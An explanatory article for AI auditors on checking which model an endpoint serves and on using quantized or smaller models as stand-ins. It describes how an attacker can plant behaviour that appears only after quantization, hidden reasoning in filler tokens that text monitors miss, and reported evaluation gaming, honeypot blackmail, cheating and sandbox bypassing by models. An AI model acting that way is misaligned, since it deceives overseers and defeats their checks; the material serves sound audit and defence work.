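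Log probabilities from the endpoint can't fully replace the local copy, because the tokens that best reveal a substitute are often far down the named model's ranking. When Mei and colleagues scored only the 20 likeliest tokens, the test's power for long Qwen answers fell from 0.69 to 0.08.

| Test | What the endpoint must return | What the auditor also needs | Requests in the studies |
|---|---|---|---|
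| Model equality testing | Several answers per prompt | Sample answers from an authentic copy | 250 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | One answer per prompt | A local copy that generates 100 answers per prompt | 100 |
| Log probability comparison | Log probabilities | A local copy for replay | Varies |
| Log Probability Tracking | One token's log probability | Earlier results from the same endpoint | Repeated one-token requests |
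| IRIS | Random strings | Answers from a trusted endpoint and likely substitutes | 80 for mixed traffic |
| API-TAIL | One answer per prompt | A local copy for scoring and calibration | 200 |

A local test makes sense when the main study is much larger than the test. An auditor could rent one GPU for a few hours to check an endpoint for Gemma 4 31B, then collect a million answers through it. On OpenRouter, the auditor should choose one provider and turn off automatic switching to others. Otherwise the test and the study may use different hosts.

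### Attested hardware

Attestation relies on a signed statement from the chip instead of statistics. The host runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of the hardware that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. If that software also checks a hash of the weights, the customer can compare both hashes with those of the published files. Changing a single weight would change the hash, so the comparison would reveal even slight quantization.

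Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs support this. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B in vLLM on one H100 with and without the protection. The protection reduced total output by 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15 percent with a single request. The delay before the first token rose by 9 to 16 percent. A busy host could accept such losses, but the test didn't cover models that need several GPUs.

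The main limit of attestation is that the host has to offer it, and a dishonest host has no reason to. The customer also has to know the correct fingerprint, which requires open software and an agreed way to publish hashes of the weights. A host that uses a private inference engine can prove that the engine hasn't changed but not what it does. The fingerprint won't reveal a system prompt that enters from outside the protected software. Attestation also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, because a hardware flaw would undermine every signature.

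In principle, a host could prove mathematically that it ran the right calculation, without special hardware, but this is far too slow for language models. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

### How official evaluators handle the problem

Government evaluators can avoid these tests by running the weights themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with H200, B200 and B300 GPUs, without sending any questions to Z.ai's service or any other host. The report warns that tests of those services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

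Because the evaluators hosted the model themselves, they knew which weights produced the answers, but they still had to choose the precision and settings. They used the FP8 version instead of the 16-bit one because Z.ai seemed to serve FP8 to its users. They also followed Z.ai's recommendations for temperature, system prompt, context length and reasoning. These choices can change the scores. On mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

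To check the set-up, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks, one for science and one for mathematics. A wrong template or a broken engine would probably have lowered these scores. The check is weaker evidence about precision, because 8-bit copies differed little from the originals in Cai and colleagues' benchmarks. CAISI's two benchmarks measured ability, so the results can't confirm that the FP8 version refuses the same requests as the 16-bit one.

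The evaluators added no filters to GLM-5.2 because someone who downloads the model gets none. Their findings on safeguards therefore apply to a privately run copy, not to a hosted service that adds its own filters.

Self-hosting is harder when a model is very large or its weights aren't public yet. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI published the weights. The evaluators ran only selected tests, citing K3's hosting set-up without describing it. As a result, their estimate of K3's overall ability in the area they studied rested on one benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than those for other models. The 12 August version still gives this explanation, although the weights had been public for two weeks. Outside groups with enough GPUs can now run further tests on the weights.

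## Compressed and smaller models as stand-ins

CAISI had enough GPUs to run GLM-5.2 at the precision that Z.ai seemed to serve. An auditor with less GPU memory can compress a model's weights further or study a smaller model from the same family. An auditor who compresses the weights assumes that rounding them doesn't change the behaviour under study. A smaller model has different weights, so an auditor who uses one assumes that the behaviour comes from something both models share, such as training data, and doesn't depend on size.

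### How rounding changes answers

If quantization changes a weight matrix from W to W + E, the layer's output for an input x changes from Wx to Wx + Ex. The extra term enters the residual stream, so every later layer receives a slightly altered vector, and each token's final score changes a little.

At 8 bits, these shifts seem to matter little for ordinary answers. Benchmark scores barely changed in Cai and colleagues' experiments, and Zhu and colleagues' test rarely detected 8-bit copies. It detected 4-bit copies far more often, so rounding to 4 bits detectably changes the text.

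Benchmarks are a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 tries, and quantization raises the score (logit) of "Sure" by 1 relative to the opening of a refusal. The odds of complying rise by a factor of e (about 2.7). The model still refuses more than 99.7 percent of the time, so a test of a few hundred requests would probably show no change. Over a million requests, the number of dangerous answers would rise from 1,000 to about 2,700.

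If the two openings had been equally likely, the same shift would have raised the compliance rate from 50 to 73 percent. A comparison of refusals should therefore include borderline requests, where a small shift changes the compliance rate most. The same applies to honesty tests in which a model sometimes lies and sometimes confesses.

### How rounding affects probes, steering and autoencoders

A compressed copy has the same layers and vector widths as the original, so an auditor can apply a probe trained on one directly to the other. If rounding adds an error e to the activation h, the probe's raw score, w·h + b, changes by w·e.

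If quantization shifts every score by the same amount, the probe still ranks deceptive answers above honest ones as well as before, but its alarm threshold is wrong. Suppose honest answers' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms on 1 percent of them. If quantization raises every score by 0.5, the false-alarm rate becomes 3.4 percent. The auditor can correct this by running a few hundred honest answers through the quantized copy and choosing a new threshold. If the errors instead vary widely from text to text, no threshold will help, and the auditor has to retrain the probe.

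An auditor can also add the same steering vector to both copies, but the later layers of one copy may respond more strongly than those of the other. Comparing the copies at several steering strengths would show any such difference.

A sparse autoencoder feature that barely activates in one copy of the model may stay off in the other. Overall reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to rare features, so the auditor should check the features the audit relies on, using texts expected to activate them.

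### A case: hidden arithmetic in 4-bit copies

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) used 4-bit copies of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 to study reasoning that never appears in a model's text. The work was done on three to four H200s. DeepSeek-V3's original 8-bit weights take 671 GB, more than the 564 GB that four of these cards hold. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-V3 fitted on three cards and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 on four.

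The researchers asked questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and told the models to answer immediately. They inserted meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. With filler, K2's accuracy on these sums rose from 27 to 36 percent, and DeepSeek-V3's from 21 to 24 percent. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on chained equations rose from 31 to 61 percent.

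The logit lens showed what the models computed while processing the dots. In DeepSeek-V3, the first atomic number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing.

To test whether the model used this information, the researchers copied the KV cache for the dots from one question into another, using pairs of simpler questions. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the second question's most likely next tokens. They also gave the lens's 50 strongest tokens to a second language model, which identified the hidden values 82 to 94 percent of the time at best, while a monitor that reads only text would have seen only dots.

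Brauer and colleagues checked whether these results were side effects of compression. Filler improved performance both through a hosted API and on the local 4-bit copies. The team also repeated one analysis, of sums of two atomic numbers, on DeepSeek-V3's official FP8 weights, using the same 1,000 questions. The table shows how often both hidden numbers appeared when the model answered correctly.

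| Where both hidden numbers appeared | 4-bit copy | 8-bit original |
|---|---|---|
| Among the lens's top 2 numbers | 34.0% | 28.6% |
| Among the lens's top 10 numbers | 63.1% | 63.6% |
| Among the second model's top 2 guesses | 82.4% | 86.6% |
| Among the second model's top 10 guesses | 93.0% | 95.2% |

The 5.4-point gap in the first row may be due to chance. The 4-bit copy answered 244 of the questions correctly, and if the original answered about as many correctly, the standard error of the difference is roughly 4 points. However, the signal for the second number peaked four positions later in the original, so a monitor tuned to one position in the 4-bit copy could have read a weaker signal at that position in the original.

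The check did not cover the cache experiments or any of the analyses of K2's internals, which used only 4-bit copies, and Brauer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not repeat everything at higher precision. The logit lens needs no training, so its stability is weak evidence that a probe trained on the 4-bit copy would work on the original.

The choice of copy may have helped. In the K2 copy, only the routed experts have 4-bit weights, while attention and the shared experts stay at 16 bits. Another nominally 4-bit copy might have given different results if its attention weights were also 4-bit.

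### Kimi K3 has no higher-precision original

An auditor can compare a 4-bit copy of DeepSeek-V3 with the weights that DeepSeek released. No such comparison is possible for Kimi K3 because the 4-bit model is itself the reference. Moonshot trained it in the 4-bit format MXFP4 from the fine-tuning stage onward. According to NVIDIA, the activations were in an 8-bit format, MXFP8. In this kind of training, the forward pass uses rounded numbers, so the weights adjust to the rounding errors.

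NVIDIA lists only its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, as supported hardware. According to Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, the user who ran K3 on 16 older H200s had to use 16-bit activations instead of 8-bit ones.

If an activation is 1.18 after scaling, an 8-bit format with three fraction bits rounds it to 1.125, while BF16 stores about 1.180. The H200's BF16 value is more precise, but K3's training would have used the 8-bit one. Such differences may have little effect on most answers, but they can change which experts the router selects. The user measured speed and memory but didn't check whether the answers changed.

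An auditor could look for a large effect by repeating a published benchmark. NVIDIA lists a score of 93.5 percent for K3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. With so few questions, one run has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so only a loss of roughly 5 points or more would stand out.

Comparing token probabilities is more sensitive. The auditor could spend about $300 to rent eight B300s for four hours and generate a few hundred answers in K3's native format. Replaying these answers on the H200s would show how much the probabilities and the selected experts differ. Running the whole audit on B300s would avoid the problem.

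An audit of a hosted service should match the format the host serves, which isn't always the native one. If a host serves K3 on older chips, for example, its customers use the version with 16-bit activations.

### Models that misbehave only when quantized

Researchers have shown that a model can behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. Someone can create such a model on purpose because many different weights round to the same value. In MXFP4 with a scale of 1/64, for example, every weight between about 0.039 and 0.055 becomes 3/64.

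An attacker first trains a model to misbehave and notes the range within which each weight would round to the same value when quantized. The attacker then trains the model to behave well again, but keeps every weight within its range. An auditor who tests the result at full precision sees good behaviour. When a user quantizes it, every weight rounds to the same value as in the misbehaving model, which undoes the second round of training.

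An audit's results therefore apply only to the version tested. A model that passes at 16 bits may fail at 4 bits, and one 4-bit copy may pass where another fails, because quantization methods choose scales differently. The risk is greatest with weights from an unfamiliar source. The auditor should record a hash of the files, along with the quantization method, the inference engine and the type of GPU. If most people run a particular 4-bit file, the auditor should test that file.

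### Behaviour found only in large models

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Evaluation gaming is when the model also changes its behaviour because it recognises the test. Read and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, found signs of gaming in the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 and awareness in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, but didn't find the same in smaller models.

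The tests of K2.5 included honeypots, which are invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. One, from Anthropic, gives the model a chance to blackmail someone. In about a quarter of its runs, K2.5 wrote that it might be in a test, but it chose blackmail about as often in those runs as in the others.

An auditor who used a small model as a stand-in for GLM-5 would have missed the gaming. The difference between GLM-5 and K2.5 suggests that another large model might not have been a better choice. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports similar variation in tests by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, in June 2026. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on the laboratory's measure of evaluation awareness, GLM 5.1 scored 39 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17 percent.

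The filler experiments show the same pattern. Brauer and colleagues cite earlier work in which filler didn't help older commercial models, and small transformers learned to use it only after special training. An auditor using a small stand-in could have concluded that filler has no effect. But even the 480-billion-parameter Qwen 3 improved only from 43 to 47 percent on a spelling task and not at all on addition.

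Prompts can also affect comparisons between models of different sizes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes a survey in which most open-weight models almost never mentioned being in a test when run on Anthropic's scenarios. Removing metacognitive instructions, which ask a model to reflect on its own thinking, eliminated awareness even in capable models. If an auditor gives such an instruction to the large model but not the small one, any difference in their results may come from the prompt.

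### Findings that carry over between sizes

Internal signs of evaluation awareness appear in much smaller models. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used linear probes on 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They found that awareness grew with size as a power law, a × N^k, where N is the number of parameters and a and k are constants. An auditor could in principle measure a few small models and predict the result for a larger one.

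Applying the formula to GLM-5 would be risky. It isn't clear whether to use the model's 744 billion total parameters, which is more than ten times the largest size Chaudhary and colleagues studied, or its 40 billion active parameters, which is within their range. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also cites a warning that probes may respond to the format of test prompts. If larger models represent format more distinctly, probe scores could rise with size even if the models were no better at recognising a test.

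These results are compatible with Read and colleagues' findings, because a model can contain information without acting on it. In one experiment in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), rewording the questions lowered a model's accuracy to below chance. A probe trained only on the original wording still scored at least 0.98 on the reworded questions, where guessing would score 0.5.

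*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* reports another experiment, which used Llama 3.1 8B and controlled for prompt format. A direction in the model's activations distinguished test-like from ordinary prompts with a score of about 0.81, but it did not detect deliberate underperformance. A small model can therefore help an auditor develop a probe for test recognition, but it can't show whether a larger model will underperform when it recognises a test.

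Some relationships hold across models of different sizes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* compared several measures in 32 to 36 open models. After controlling for size, models that scored higher on the awareness measure tended to score lower on the safety measure, with a correlation of −0.77. No other pair of measures had a significant correlation. An auditor should therefore use the same awareness test on the stand-in and the target, since a different test may measure something else.

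The effects of an intervention may carry over less well. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering three open-weight reasoning models towards or away from test awareness changed their behaviour, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model and the task. The effect of steering a small model towards honesty, for example, might not predict the effect of the same method on a large one.

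Similar training may matter more than similar size when an auditor chooses a stand-in. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations but no clear trend as models became more capable. The Decoder's *every frontier ai model tested by britains safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute as saying that the details of training also shape cheating. GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet for answers, while Claude models tended to bypass their sandbox's restrictions. This is a reason to prefer a smaller model with training similar to the target's over a model of the target's size from another developer.

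An auditor usually can't apply a probe or autoencoder trained on one model directly to a model of another size, because the two models' activation vectors have different lengths. The auditor can reuse the labelled examples, the code and any attack prompts, but has to train a new probe.

If an auditor's GPUs can hold either a large model at 4 bits or a smaller one at 16 bits, the compressed large model is usually the better stand-in. Eight 80 GB GPUs, for example, can hold GLM-5 at 4 bits. This copy differs from GLM-5 only by rounding errors, while a smaller model may lack the behaviour being audited entirely. Small models are still useful for experiments that need hundreds of attempts.

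### Checking a stand-in against the full model

The most direct way to check a stand-in is to rerun a random sample of the audit's prompts on the full model and compare the results prompt by prompt, because totals can hide differences. Suppose a 4-bit copy refuses 430 of 500 requests and the original refuses 425. The totals are almost equal, but if 25 requests are refused only by the copy and 20 only by the original, the two disagree on 45 requests, or 9 percent.

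Some of those disagreements may come from random sampling. Running the original model twice with different seeds shows how often two runs of the same model disagree. If they disagree on 8 percent of requests, compression has added little disagreement, but if they disagree on only 1 percent, the copy is a poor stand-in for the original in a study of refusals.

Sample size limits what the auditor can conclude. If the two models agree on all 300 prompts in a random sample, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 1 percent, since a rate of 1 percent would produce at least one disagreement about 95 percent of the time. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 prompts would almost certainly not appear in the sample. The auditor should also rerun every prompt that drew a suspicious result from the stand-in, along with a set of borderline requests, and report these separately from the random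 sample.

A hosted endpoint is enough to compare text if it serves the right model at a known precision. Comparing internals requires the full weights, but only briefly. An auditor could study GLM-5 at 4 bits for weeks, then spend about $130 to rent eight H200s for three hours and replay a few hundred texts at 8 bits. The replay would show whether the probe still separates the two groups, whether its threshold needs to change and whether the important autoencoder features still respond.

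An auditor using smaller models as stand-ins should first test at least two sizes from the target's family. If a behaviour gets stronger with size, the target may show more of it, but only a test on the target can confirm this. If neither small model shows the behaviour, the target may still have it, as GLM-5 did.
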